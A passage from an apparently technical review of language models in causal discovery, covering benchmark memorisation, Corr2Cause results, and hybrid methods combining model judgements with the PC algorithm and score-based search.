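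Tench and Demeester ran a simpler check on gpt-5-nano, asking it to list the arrows of five graphs from little more than their names. For Asia, it returned every variable except "tuberculosis or lung cancer", and drew arrows from each of those two diseases straight to the X-ray and to shortness of breath. Its other four arrows matched the original exactly. It recalled the other graphs poorly or not at all:

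- For a graph about football betting, it got two of the 15 arrows right.
- For one about property investment, it got none.
- For one about respiratory disease, only five of the 20 variables it listed were in the graph.
- For Alarm, it returned an empty list.

As gpt-5-nano is the smallest model in its family, larger ones may remember more.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether their 12 models could reproduce the six graphs when given a reference to the original publication and a description of the field. They flagged only five of the 72 combinations of model and graph for possible memorisation, and all five involved Asia. Llama-3.3-70B came closest, with a version one edit away from the original. This check can't rule out that the models had seen the other graphs, but it suggests that memorisation is mainly a problem with the small, famous ones. The models also proposed too many arrows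 on the other five graphs.

### Four graphs from after the training data ended

To find out how GPT-4 does on graphs it could not have memorised, Srivastava and colleagues collected four that scientists had published after 2021, when the training data of the GPT-4 version they used ended:

- **Alzheimer's disease.** Five experts each drew a graph connecting age, sex, education and features of brain scans. The final version contains the arrows that at least two of them had drawn.
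- **COVID-19 in the lungs.** Between seven and 12 experts worked out, over several sessions, how the infection leads to breathing problems and other symptoms.
- **COVID-19 complications.** The same project extended its graph to the heart, liver, kidneys and blood vessels.
- **Bus delays in Stockholm.** Nobody knows the full graph. Experts listed ten arrows that should exist and ten that should not.

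Srivastava and colleagues also ran seven kinds of statistical algorithm on data that they had generated from the expert graphs with non-linear equations. The F1 scores were:

| Graph | Variables | Arrows | GPT-4, breadth-first | GPT-4, pairwise | Best statistical algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 11 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 19 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
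| Bus delays | 11 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| COVID-19 complications | 63 | 138 | 0.05 | not run | 0.04 |

All of these are far below the 0.93 for Asia. GPT-4 clearly beat the statistical algorithms on only one of the four graphs. It roughly tied on Alzheimer's disease and lost on bus delays, and no method worked on the largest graph. With data from linear equations, the best statistical scores were 0.37, 0.48, 0.72 and 0.07, in the order of the table. Hybrid methods that combined GPT-4's graph with a statistical algorithm did better than GPT-4 alone on all four graphs.

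The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4. The algorithms' data came from the experts' graph, so that graph was correct by construction for them, whereas GPT-4 had to work out what a group of experts had agreed on.

It also made a different kind of error from the models that Kumar and colleagues tested. In the breadth-first search on COVID-19 in the lungs, nine of the ten arrows it proposed were correct, but it missed the other 11 correct arrows. On Alzheimer's disease, nine of the 13 arrows it proposed were correct. A scientist could use such a graph as a reliable but incomplete first draft. The pairwise questions produced more false arrows than true ones on all three graphs where Srivastava and colleagues tried them.

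### Whether the new graphs are unseen or simply harder

Srivastava and colleagues attribute the high scores on classic graphs largely to memorisation, but the new graphs may also be harder and have less certain answer keys.

The shortage of arrows in large graphs explains at most part of the drop. The imaginary model from earlier, which finds 90% of true arrows and adds false ones to 10% of the other pairs, would score 0.87 on COVID-19 in the lungs, 0.86 on Alzheimer's disease, 0.77 on bus delays and 0.56 on COVID-19 complications. The first two scores slightly exceed its 0.84 on Asia because those graphs have more arrows for their size. GPT-4 must therefore have judged individual pairs less accurately than it did on Asia.

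Differences between versions of GPT-4 don't explain much either. Jiralerspong and colleagues got their 0.93 with a newer version than Srivastava and colleagues used for their main results. But when Srivastava and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-4-Turbo, it did better on Alzheimer's disease, slightly worse on COVID-19 in the lungs and about the same overall.

The score on Child fits less well with memorisation as the main explanation. Child has been public since 1993, and GPT-4 could list all its variables from the name, yet breadth-first search scored only 0.46 on it, lower than on two of the four unseen graphs. The subject and size of a graph evidently matter a lot even when a model has probably seen it. Asia is easy as well as famous, because most of its arrows are common knowledge. Its score of 0.93 is therefore a poor baseline for judging how much worse GPT-4 does on unseen graphs.

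Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín-Diz (2025), in *CausalGraphBench*, also report that performance fell as graphs grew, whichever method they used to question the models. *CauTion* (2026) describes a sharp drop on larger graphs for breadth-first search and other methods that ask a model for the whole graph.

Some of the arrows counted as GPT-4's errors may be correct. The experts on Alzheimer's disease disagreed substantially, and an arrow that only one of them had drawn counts as false. On bus delays, GPT-4's scores imply that it proposed 16 arrows and that 12 of them counted as wrong. The experts had ruled out only ten arrows, so they had given no opinion on at least two of the 12. Older graphs have similar problems. Alarm, which describes patients under anaesthetic, shows no causal connection between a kinked breathing tube and a shunt (blood passing through the lungs without picking up oxygen).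 Tench and Demeester think that a model could reasonably propose one.

The completion tests don't settle whether GPT-4 had memorised the graphs. On the new graphs, it scored zero when given the name and all the variables and asked to list the arrows, which Srivastava and colleagues take as strong evidence that it had not memorised them. But GPT-4 scored 0.60 and 0.56 on two of the same graphs using breadth-first search, so it must have had some idea where the arrows go. It may have scored zero because it declined to answer or used the wrong format. A high completion score doesn't prove memorisation either, because GPT-4 supplied every missing variable of the smaller COVID-19 graph when given three quarters of the variables, although it could not have seen that graph in training.

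### Disguised and newly built graphs

A more direct way to separate the effects of memory and difficulty is to disguise a graph and see whether the score falls. KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026) did this in *DMCD* with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. GPT-5.2 drafts a graph from the names and descriptions of the variables, statistical tests on the data flag possible mistakes, and GPT-5.2 then revises the draft. The researchers work for Causify AI, which is building the method into a product.

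KaPatel and colleagues replaced the variable names with neutral labels such as X1, reworded the descriptions and removed the dataset's name. On a graph of six weather and ecosystem variables, the average F1 score rose from 0.75 to 0.79 after these changes. On graphs about computer systems, scores after the changes reached 0.88. Scores fell noticeably only on a message-processing system, whose data they had prepared in two ways. They dropped from 0.42 to 0.33 with one version and from 0.61 to 0.49 with the other.

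GPT-5.2 evidently did not need to recognise most of these datasets to do well. However, the datasets are much less famous than Asia, and GPT-5.2 could not identify the papers they came from even with the original descriptions. The statistical tests may have corrected some bad drafts, so the scores don't show how well GPT-5.2 would do without them. Developers have released stronger models since.

The new descriptions used to disguise a benchmark can themselves reveal the graph's arrows. For example, describing a variable as "shortness of breath resulting from bronchitis" would reveal that bronchitis causes it. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) describes an audit in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rated, on scales from 0 to 10, how easily a model could identify each benchmark and how much of the graph it could infer from the text.

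Researchers can also avoid memorised benchmarks by building new graphs. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) starts from random patterns of arrows and searches CauseNet, the database of causal claims from the web, for real concepts that fit them. Each link may appear separately in a model's training data, but the whole graph is very unlikely to. This prevents models from recalling a complete answer but still lets them draw on the background knowledge that makes them useful. The graphs are less realistic than those of Srivastava and colleagues because no scientist had a reason to study those variables together.

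Once a new graph is public, later models can memorise it, so Srivastava and colleagues recommend making fresh benchmarks from each year's research papers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, face the same problem with a different kind of model, which trains on large numbers of artificial datasets and looks for causes in the data alone. They built 1,200 causal systems for testing, published half, and held back the rest to release gradually in later versions.

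## Inferring causes from correlations and raw numbers

When KaPatel and colleagues disguised their graphs, they kept a description of each variable, so GPT-5.2 could still use what it knew about weather or computer systems. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) removed the subject matter altogether. Its benchmark, Corr2Cause, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2024, refers to variables only by letters, so background knowledge doesn't help. Each item lists which variables correlate and which are independent, sometimes given the values of others, followed by a causal claim such as "A directly causes C". The model has to decide whether the claim follows.

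### A Corr2Cause item worked by hand

Jin and colleagues generated the items by computer. They listed every distinct causal graph with two to six variables and grouped those that imply the same independences, which are called Markov equivalent. Each item contains a claim about a direct cause, indirect cause, common cause or common effect. The correct answer is "yes" if the claim holds in every graph of the group, and "no" otherwise. There are about 208,000 items, including 1,162 in the test set.

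In one item, A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A and B are independent. Jin and colleagues based the benchmark on the PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery, which solves the item as follows:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent, either on their own or given others. This removes the line between A and B and leaves A – C – B.
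3. Look for colliders. If C were the middle of a chain or a fork, A and B would correlate. They don't, so both lines must point into C, which gives A → C ← B.
4. Add a direction to any remaining line if the opposite direction would create a loop or a new collider. Here no lines remain.

Only one graph fits, so A and B each directly cause C, their common effect. It does not follow that A causes B, or that A and B have a common cause.

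Most items are less conclusive. Suppose instead that all three variables correlate, but A and B are independent given C. The chains A → C → B and B → C → A and the fork A ← C → B then fit equally well. A directly causes C only in the first chain, so the claim that it does may be true, but the correct answer is "no" because the claim does not follow from the premises.

The conclusion that A causes C assumes, among other things, that no hidden variable affects two of the listed ones. Each item includes this assumption by calling the variables a closed system. At the researchers' request, GPT-4 turned the collider item into a story in which A is eating junk food, B is watching television and C is obesity. In a real survey, poverty might cause both junk food consumption and obesity, and a chronic illness might cause both television watching and obesity. The correlations could then be the same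 even if neither habit affected weight. The correlations would still rule out obesity as a cause of either habit, since that would make the two habits correlate.

The algorithm also assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that effects never cancel out exactly. Suppose B raises C by one unit, C raises A by one unit, and B also directly lowers A by one unit. A and B are then independent and each correlates with C, as in the item, but C causes A.

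Finally, the items present correlations as facts, but researchers have to estimate them. In a sample of 100 people, a correlation below about 0.2 is hard to distinguish from zero.

### GPT-4 and the fine-tuned models

Jin and colleagues scored models by the F1 score of their "yes" answers rather than by accuracy, because always answering "no" would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4 scored 0.29, little better than random guessing (0.20) or always answering "yes" (0.26). The highest score among the 17 models was 0.33, from BART MNLI, a much smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

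GPT-4 rejected every claim that one variable directly causes another, including the correct ones. It accepted every correct claim about a common cause, but only 12% of the common-cause claims it accepted were correct. It may have been applying the familiar warning that a correlation can come from a third variable, without checking the independences. The prompt also told it to answer only "yes" or "no", which left it no room to work through the algorithm. Jin and colleagues asked only the weaker GPT-3.5 to reason step by step, as part of an improved prompt that raised its score from 0.22 to 0.25.

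They then *fine-tuned* 17 models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Scores on the original test set rose as high as 0.95. To see whether the models had learned to reason, the researchers reworded the claims in one version of the test set and reversed the alphabet in another, so that A became Z and B became Y. Neither change affects the correct answers, but scores collapsed:

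| Fine-tuned model | Original | Reworded claims | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| GPT2-Large | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The models had probably learned shortcuts. For example, the phrase "a cause for" appears much more often in claims whose correct answer is "no". With renamed variables, the best model's score for one type of indirect-cause claim fell from 0.97 to 0.29.

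### Reasoning models

*Reasoning models*, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before they answer, do far better without any fine-tuning on Corr2Cause. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025), in *Structured Thinking Matters*, tested Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The newest results come from Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, who tested the last four models in this table:

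| Model | Year of test | F1 with a single prompt | F1 when the model first writes out a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| o3-mini | 2025 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The single prompt for Qwen3-32B contained only the question, while the other prompts also explained the PC algorithm, so part of the improvement over GPT-4 comes from better instructions. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues had already raised the scores of five earlier models by leading them through the algorithm one question at a time (*Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, 2024). The 2026 models in the table are small, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

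Renaming variables or rewording claims barely affects the newer models. In a single run on each test set, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.73 on the original items, 0.72 with renamed variables and 0.75 with reworded claims. The items and their answers have been public since 2023, so a recent model may have seen them in training. The altered versions are public too, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a newly generated test would be.

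When Qwen3.5-27B fails, it often loses track of a long argument. One item with five variables included the claim that A and C have a common effect. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning, wrongly removed the line between A and D, and answered "no". When Sun and colleagues made it record the graph in a fixed format before judging the claim, it found the collider A → D ← C and answered "yes". Writing the same analysis as ordinary prose lowered the overall score from 0.73 to 0.68.

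The two research groups disagree about which step causes the most trouble. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar scored each stage separately, and o3-mini got 1.00 for finding the lines, 0.99 for the colliders, 0.95 for the remaining directions and 0.84 for judging the claim. The lower final score suggests that models mostly fail at the last stage, although it includes earlier mistakes because each stage started from the previous one's output. Sun and colleagues ran a better test by replacing Qwen3.5-27B's graph with the correct one. This removed most of the remaining errors, so the model's main difficulty was producing a usable graph.

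Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, report much worse results. In their tests, the reasoning model GLM-5.1 had an F1 of only 0.34, averaged over the six kinds of claim, which is not directly comparable with the other scores. But GLM-5.1's accuracy was also only 37.5%, while the older o3-mini reached 90% in Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar's test. This gap suggests a problem with the prompt or the scoring.

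They also offer a proof that fine-tuning and prompting cannot solve the problem. The proof covers predictors that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, with a limit on the weights. If two question-and-answer texts are nearly identical, such a predictor must give them nearly identical scores. The mathematics is sound, but it probably does not describe a model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before answering.

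Their main example also conflicts with Corr2Cause's rules. They write that a chain and a fork produce the same list of correlations but need opposite answers, whereas in Corr2Cause the same list and claim always have the same answer. Their alternative method repeatedly asks a model about the effects of interventions. They test it on 18,000 items with larger graphs, and their best result is 86%, but the correct answer to every item is "no", so always answering "no" would score 100%.

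### Data in the prompt

Corr2Cause supplies a correct list of correlations, but a researcher usually starts with a table of measurements. A model can read the numbers as text in its prompt, or write and run a program that analyses them.

Reading raw data as text is laborious. Calculating one correlation from 100 rows takes about 300 multiplications. Summary statistics leave much less to do. If the relationships are linear and the noise is normally distributed, the correlation between A and B among cases with the same value of C is

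r<sub>AB·C</sub> = (r<sub>AB</sub> − r<sub>AC</sub>r<sub>BC</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>AC</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>BC</sub>²))

Suppose A and B each have a correlation of 0.6 with C. If A and B have a correlation of 0.36 with each other, their partial correlation given C is 0, as it should be for a chain or fork with C in the middle. If they are uncorrelated with each other, their partial correlation given C is −0.56, which indicates that C is a collider. A model that can do this arithmetic could turn a table of correlations into the kind of list that Corr2Cause provides.

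In *Can LLMs Leverage Observational Data?*, Susanti and Färber (2025) added either 100 rows of data or a table of correlations to prompts that asked GPT-4 about three small graphs. With pairwise questions, the largest gain in F1 was 0.11, from 0.47 to 0.58 on the Asia graph. If GPT-4 found seven of Asia's eight arrows both times, its false arrows would have fallen from about 15 to nine. Adding the correlations sometimes lowered the score.

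The prompts still contained the variable names, so GPT-4 could combine the data with what it knew or remembered about these graphs. A hundred rows also provide little evidence about some of the arrows in the Asia graph. Under the graph's standard probabilities, 1% of patients have visited Asia, so a hundred rows would include about one such patient.

In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did a similar experiment with 14 graphs of 5 to 76 variables and found no consistent benefit from including data in the prompt. GPT-4o's F1 score rose on five graphs and fell on nine, with an average change of −0.02. With data in the prompt, the older GPT-3.5 failed to produce a result on 11 of the 14.

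These F1 scores probably don't follow the usual definition. On Alarm, which has 46 arrows, GPT-4o's graphs averaged 406 errors when the prompt included no data. That would keep an ordinary F1 score below 0.2, but the paper reports 0.47. The error counts rose on ten of the 14 graphs when the prompt included data, which supports the same conclusion as the F1 scores.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether more precise numbers help. They generated 100 rows of data from chains, forks and colliders with three variables, rounded the values to between one and eight significant digits, and asked six models which variables were correlated or conditionally dependent. The models did slightly better with one or two digits than with more. At high precision their F1 scores approached 0.5, which Wu and colleagues equate with random guessing. They attribute this to models splitting long numbers into fragments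 of text and losing track of the values.

This is a weakness in reading numbers, but the task required statistics rather than causal reasoning. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and had to judge 300 numbers without running calculations.

Current models can avoid the problem by working as agents and writing a few lines of code that load a file, compute the correlations to full precision and run the PC algorithm. The length of the numbers and the number of rows then make no difference.

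*CausalDS* (2026) tests models as data-science agents on causal problems. GPT-6 had pass rates of 96% and 90% on two parts of the benchmark, compared with 81% and 69% for the earlier GPT-5.5. A high pass rate is evidence that an agent can carry out an analysis, but running code cannot determine the direction of causation when the data are consistent with either direction.

### The factorisation argument

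Wu and colleagues argue that the way language models work makes them unsuitable for causal discovery, whatever their scores. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it, so it represents the probability of a text as

P(x₁, …, x<sub>T</sub>) = P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁) ⋯ P(x<sub>T</sub> | x₁, …, x<sub>T−1</sub>)

A causal graph instead gives each variable a probability that depends only on its direct causes:

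P(X₁, …, X<sub>n</sub>) = P(X₁ | pa(X₁)) ⋯ P(X<sub>n</sub> | pa(X<sub>n</sub>))

Wu and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which rain makes the ground wet, and wet ground makes people walk carefully. Once we know that the ground is wet, knowing that it rained doesn't help us predict how people walk. But a language model still uses the word "rain" when it predicts the end of the sentence. The researchers conclude that predicting words in order cannot capture such independences.

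This does not follow. The first formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution and any order of the variables, as the paper acknowledges. A predictor can include rain as an input even if rain makes no difference to its predictions. Suppose people walk carefully 80% of the time on wet ground and 10% on dry ground. An accurate predictor will give 80% for wet ground with or without rain. These equal probabilities represent the independence, even though the formula includes both variables.

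Predicting variables in some orders makes an independence harder to see. In the earlier hiring example, training and family ties are independent among all applicants but related among those the firm hires. A predictor given first whether the firm hired someone and then whether they had training must use both facts to predict whether they have a relative there. Averaging its predictions over hired and rejected applicants would still show that training and family ties are unrelated.

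The second formula does not identify causes either, because it also holds for the reversed chain, in which careful walking makes the ground wet and wet ground makes it rain. The PC algorithm starts from only the independences in observed data, and how it works would be hard to explain if using the wrong factorisation ruled out causal discovery.

Words in a text are also different from variables in the world. A model can write an argument about a graph by predicting each next word, and if the argument is valid, its conclusion will be correct. Reasoning models do this on Corr2Cause. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4 both generate text one token at a time, but GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.85 and GPT-4 scores 0.29, so this way of generating text cannot explain GPT-4's low score.

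Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, tested conditional independence more directly by asking more than 20 models for probabilities when two independent causes share an effect. OpenAI's o3 treated the causes as independent, as the graph requires. Eight models failed to do so when they answered directly, but most of them improved when they reasoned step by step. Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 correctly answered 94.7% of the questions on CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions with stated probabilities.

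Wu and colleagues are right that training on next-word prediction does not guarantee correct causal conclusions. They also give this as one reason not to use a model's causal judgements as prior knowledge in statistical algorithms. Their experiments on word order are better evidence of a practical problem than the factorisation argument. When they rewrote texts so that the effect came before the cause, some of the six models became noticeably worse at recognising the relationship, especially when the text used an indirect phrase such as "stem from" instead of "because". Precision and recall also fell when they added up to 150 irrelevant words between the cause and the effect, and when they added up to ten irrelevant events or objects.

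In these tests, the models had to recognise causal relationships described in a text, so the results concern reading comprehension more than causal discovery. The results are consistent with Anuyah and colleagues' finding that models do worse when a causal relationship spans several sentences and has no signal word. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and Falcon-40B, but no reasoning models.

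## Combining a language model's knowledge with statistical algorithms

Hybrid methods combine a language model's causal judgements with a statistical algorithm that runs on data. Variable names often make the direction of a causal link obvious, but measurements are needed to show whether the variables are related in a particular population. Measurements alone often don't determine the direction. Researchers disagree about how far to trust hybrid methods, because the model's mistakes can end up in the final causal graph.

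### How the PC algorithm works

Many hybrid methods build on the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. The Corr2Cause item showed its basic steps. With real data, PC must also test whether variables are independent.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* has an example with four variables. Education and race each affect occupation, and education and occupation each affect income. Education and race are unrelated in this invented population. Given accurate tests, PC recovers the graph as follows:

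1. Draw a line between every pair of variables, which makes six lines.
2. Test each pair on its own. Education and race are independent, so remove the line between them.
3. Test the remaining pairs while holding one other variable constant, then two. Race and income are independent given both education and occupation, so remove that line too. Holding only occupation constant would not be enough, because occupation is a collider and would make race and education correlate.
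4. Look for colliders. Education and race both have a line to occupation but not to each other, and they were independent without holding occupation constant. Both lines must therefore point into occupation.
5. Orient the other lines by elimination. An arrow from income to occupation would create a second collider, so occupation causes income. An arrow from income to education would then complete a loop, so education causes income.

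If the relationships are linear and the noise is normally distributed, a common choice for steps 2 and 3 is Fisher's z test:

z = √(n − k − 3) × ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

Here r is the partial correlation, n the number of cases and k the number of variables held constant. PC keeps the line if z is far enough from zero, for example above 1.96 or below -1.96. A partial correlation of 0.15 with one variable held constant gives a z of 1.5 in a sample of 100 and 4.8 in a sample of 1,000. With the 1.96 cutoff, PC would remove this line in the smaller sample and keep it in the larger one.

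One wrong test can affect several arrows. In a sample from the four-variable graph, education and race also appeared independent among people with the same occupation, which contradicts step 4. A common variant of PC then left some lines without a direction.

With unlimited data, PC is guaranteed to find the right graph, except for edge directions that differ between Markov equivalent graphs. The guarantee depends on the assumptions described earlier, such as no hidden common causes.

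### Protecting the model's arrows

Srivastava and colleagues built a simple hybrid of PC and GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 proposes a graph by breadth-first search.
2. PC removes lines as usual, but keeps every line in GPT-4's graph even if a test finds the two variables independent.
3. PC gives those lines GPT-4's directions first, and then applies its own rules to the rest.

They tried it on the four expert graphs that GPT-4 could not have memorised, with two kinds of independence test. Fisher's test suits linear relationships, while a kernel test can also detect non-linear ones. The F1 scores on non-linear data were:

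| Graph | GPT-4 alone | PC alone (Fisher) | Hybrid (Fisher) | PC alone (kernel) | Hybrid (kernel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Bus delays | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| COVID-19 complications | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The best hybrid scores on the three smaller graphs are 0.71, 0.73 and 0.67, but they come from different statistical tests, and a researcher who didn't already know the correct graph could not tell which test to choose. With Fisher's test throughout, the hybrid still scored higher than both GPT-4 and PC on every graph, although no method was useful on the largest one.

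For COVID-19 in the lungs, the hybrid found 16 of the 20 true arrows, compared with nine for GPT-4 and one for PC. PC had probably kept many of the right lines but couldn't orient them, and GPT-4's arrows let PC's rules orient more of them. The hybrid also proposed nine false arrows, compared with GPT-4's one.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. In another experiment in the same paper, the hybrid scored only 0.63 on COVID-19 in the lungs and 0.62 on Alzheimer's disease, slightly above GPT-4 alone. The bus-delay result also doesn't fit the description of the method. GPT-4's graph had 12 arrows that counted as wrong. If the program had protected all of them, the hybrid, with seven correct arrows, would have had a precision of at most 0.37, but the paper reports 0.64.

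Srivastava and colleagues then tried to improve the hybrid by retesting its arrows and removing some, but this made the results worse. On COVID-19 in the lungs, F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.63 after they removed 10% of the arrows, and to 0.31 after they removed half. However, they write that they sorted the arrows by ascending p-value and removed those at the top of the list. A small p-value is strong evidence of a relationship, so this procedure would remove the best-supported arrows first. If the description is accurate, the experiment does not show that removing the least-supported arrows would fail.

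They also gave PC lists of arrows to leave out. On bus delays, an expert list of forbidden arrows raised F1 from 0.67 to 0.70. When they instead forbade random selections of the arrows that GPT-4 had not proposed, scores fell on both graphs they tried. GPT-4 had missed more than half of the true arrows on each graph, so its omission of an arrow was weak evidence that the arrow didn't belong there.

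### Adding a prior to the score

Other algorithms give each possible graph a score and search for the graph with the highest one. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = log P(D | G) − (k/2) log N

The first term measures how well graph G fits the data D. The second is a penalty for complexity, where k is the number of values that the graph's equations need and N is the sample size. Several hybrid methods add a third term that is higher for graphs that agree with a model's causal judgements. Bayes' theorem supports this if the term is a log probability, because

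log P(G | D) = log P(D | G) + log P(G) + a constant

Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.1, and a model gives odds of 9 to 1 for or against an arrow between them. The prior then adds or subtracts log 9, or 2.2. The algorithm includes the arrow if the total is positive:

| Sample size | Improvement in fit | Penalty | Total without a prior | Total with prior in favour | Total with prior against |
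|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.3 | −1.8 | 0.4 | −4.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 3.8 | −0.6 |
| 10,000 | 50.3 | 4.6 | 45.6 | 47.8 | 43.4 |

The prior matters in small samples and makes almost no difference in large ones, so enough data can correct a mistaken prior about whether two variables are connected. But more data can't correct a mistaken prior about direction if A → B and B → A fit equally well. The two then have the same BIC at every sample size, so the prior alone decides between them.

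### Asking only for the order of the variables

In *Causal Order*, Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023) suggest asking a model for a causal order instead of a full graph. A causal order is a list in which every variable comes after all of its causes. To produce one, the model doesn't have to decide whether a cause is direct, which models often get wrong. In the Asia graph, for example, smoking comes before shortness of breath whether or not lung cancer lies between them.

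A causal order of the variables is often enough to choose which ones to adjust for. To estimate the effect of X on Y, a researcher can adjust for every variable that comes before X. None of these can be an effect of X, because effects come later in the order. They include all the direct causes of X, and every backdoor path begins with an arrow into X from one of those causes, so adjusting for them blocks all such paths. In the job-training example, the order is schooling, training, certificate, wages. A researcher estimating the effect of training on wages would adjust for schooling but not the certificate, and would not need to know which of the variables before training affect wages directly.

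The proof assumes no unmeasured common causes. Without that assumption, a variable that comes before X might be a collider between two hidden causes, and adjusting for it could create bias. The rule can also include variables that affect only X, which makes the estimate less precise. Some other tasks, such as calculating counterfactuals, can require the graph itself rather than just an order.

Models also have trouble producing a consistent order. On the 20-variable Child graph, GPT-4's answers to pairwise questions contained more than 10,000 loops. Vashishtha and colleagues therefore ask about three variables at a time and tell the model to avoid loops. Each pair in Child appears in 18 triplets, and they take the majority answer, using GPT-4 to break ties. If any loops remain, a program removes the least certain arrows.

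The orders built from GPT-3.5's triplets contradicted only one of the 25 true arrows in Child, none in the graph for COVID-19 in the lungs, and four in the one for Alzheimer's disease. Two much smaller models did worse on Child, where Phi-3's order contradicted 17 arrows and Llama 3 8B's contradicted 12. A random order would get 12 or 13 wrong on average. The paper reports that both models still beat GPT-4's pairwise answers. Their graphs had fewer missing, false or reversed arrows (69 for Phi-3 and 129 for Llama 3, against 148 for GPT-4) and no loops.

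Vashishtha and colleagues then gave the orders to statistical algorithms, and this usually improved the results. With 10,000 rows of data from Child, the average number of arrows running against the order fell from 2.8 to 1.0 for CaMML, a score-based algorithm. With 250 rows, it rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.5. On Asia, the order reduced the error in PC's estimate of how smoking affects shortness of breath from 0.10 to 0.02, but on the small Cancer graph, the error in another estimate rose from 0.20 to 0.30.

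### GPT-4's graphs and human approval

Most of these tests use artificial data. Constantinou, Kitson and Zanga (2024), in *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning*, also used real data and asked people what they thought of the graphs. They gave GPT-4 Turbo only the variable labels from five case studies, asked for the causal relationships using ten wordings, and combined the answers into one graph for each case.

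They invited about 1,500 students, academics and professionals to compare these graphs with graphs by domain experts and graphs that algorithms had learned from data. Only 32 people replied, and many skipped the larger graphs. The scores below run from 0 to 100, where 66 means "mostly accurate" and 33 means "mostly inaccurate":

| Case study | Variables | GPT-4 | Experts | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
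| Football matches | 9 | 70 | 70 | 43 |
| COVID-19 in the UK | 17 | 68 | 65 | 41 |
| Property investment | 27 | 62 | 58 | 46 |
| Childhood diarrhoea in India | 28 | 64 | 60 | 55 |
| Violent reoffending | 56 | 58 | 52 | 52 |

GPT-4's graphs scored highest in every case, but their lead over the experts' graphs was small given how few participants there were. Their lead over the algorithms' graphs was mostly much larger. The algorithms' graphs contained some obvious mistakes, such as an arrow from cannabis use to age, which one participant pointed out.

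Participants also guessed who or what had made each graph. On average, they correctly identified all five graphs made by algorithms. They misidentified all five expert graphs, four of them as GPT-4's, and mistook three of GPT-4's graphs for experts'.

High ratings show that a graph looks plausible to readers, but they are weaker evidence that it is correct, because the participants had no answer key and many were not specialists. The experts' COVID-19 graph had an arrow from deaths to uptake of the second vaccine dose. Two participants objected to this arrow, and one wrote, "A human could not produce this graph." The arrow makes sense if reports of deaths persuade people to get vaccinated. A model trained on what people write will tend to draw the arrows that readers expect, so it can get high ratings while repeating a common mistake. Human review is still a good way to catch absurd arrows.

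In the second part of the study, Constantinou and colleagues used GPT-4's arrows to guide seven algorithms on the four case studies with real data. They tried three methods: requiring the algorithm to include the arrows, starting its search from them, and forbidding any arrow that contradicted the order they implied. Requiring the arrows brought the learned graphs closest to the experts' graphs. Starting the search from them helped less, and enforcing the order gave mixed results, lowering F1 by up to 3% in some cases. The order came from a few arrows that GPT-4 repeated, rather than from votes on every pair as in *Causal Order*.

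Constantinou and colleagues expected arrows that appeared in at least two thirds of GPT-4's answers to help most. For required arrows, a threshold of one third worked better on average, probably because the two-thirds threshold left too few arrows to make much difference. No arrow met the two-thirds threshold in the case of violent reoffending.

The guided graphs were closer to the experts' graphs but had worse BIC scores. The worse scores are partly expected, since requiring an arrow rules out some graphs that fit better. Because the scores did not improve, the evidence of improvement depends on the experts being right. If GPT-4 and the experts share a mistaken belief, adding it to the graph would count as an improvement.

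### The case against model-derived priors

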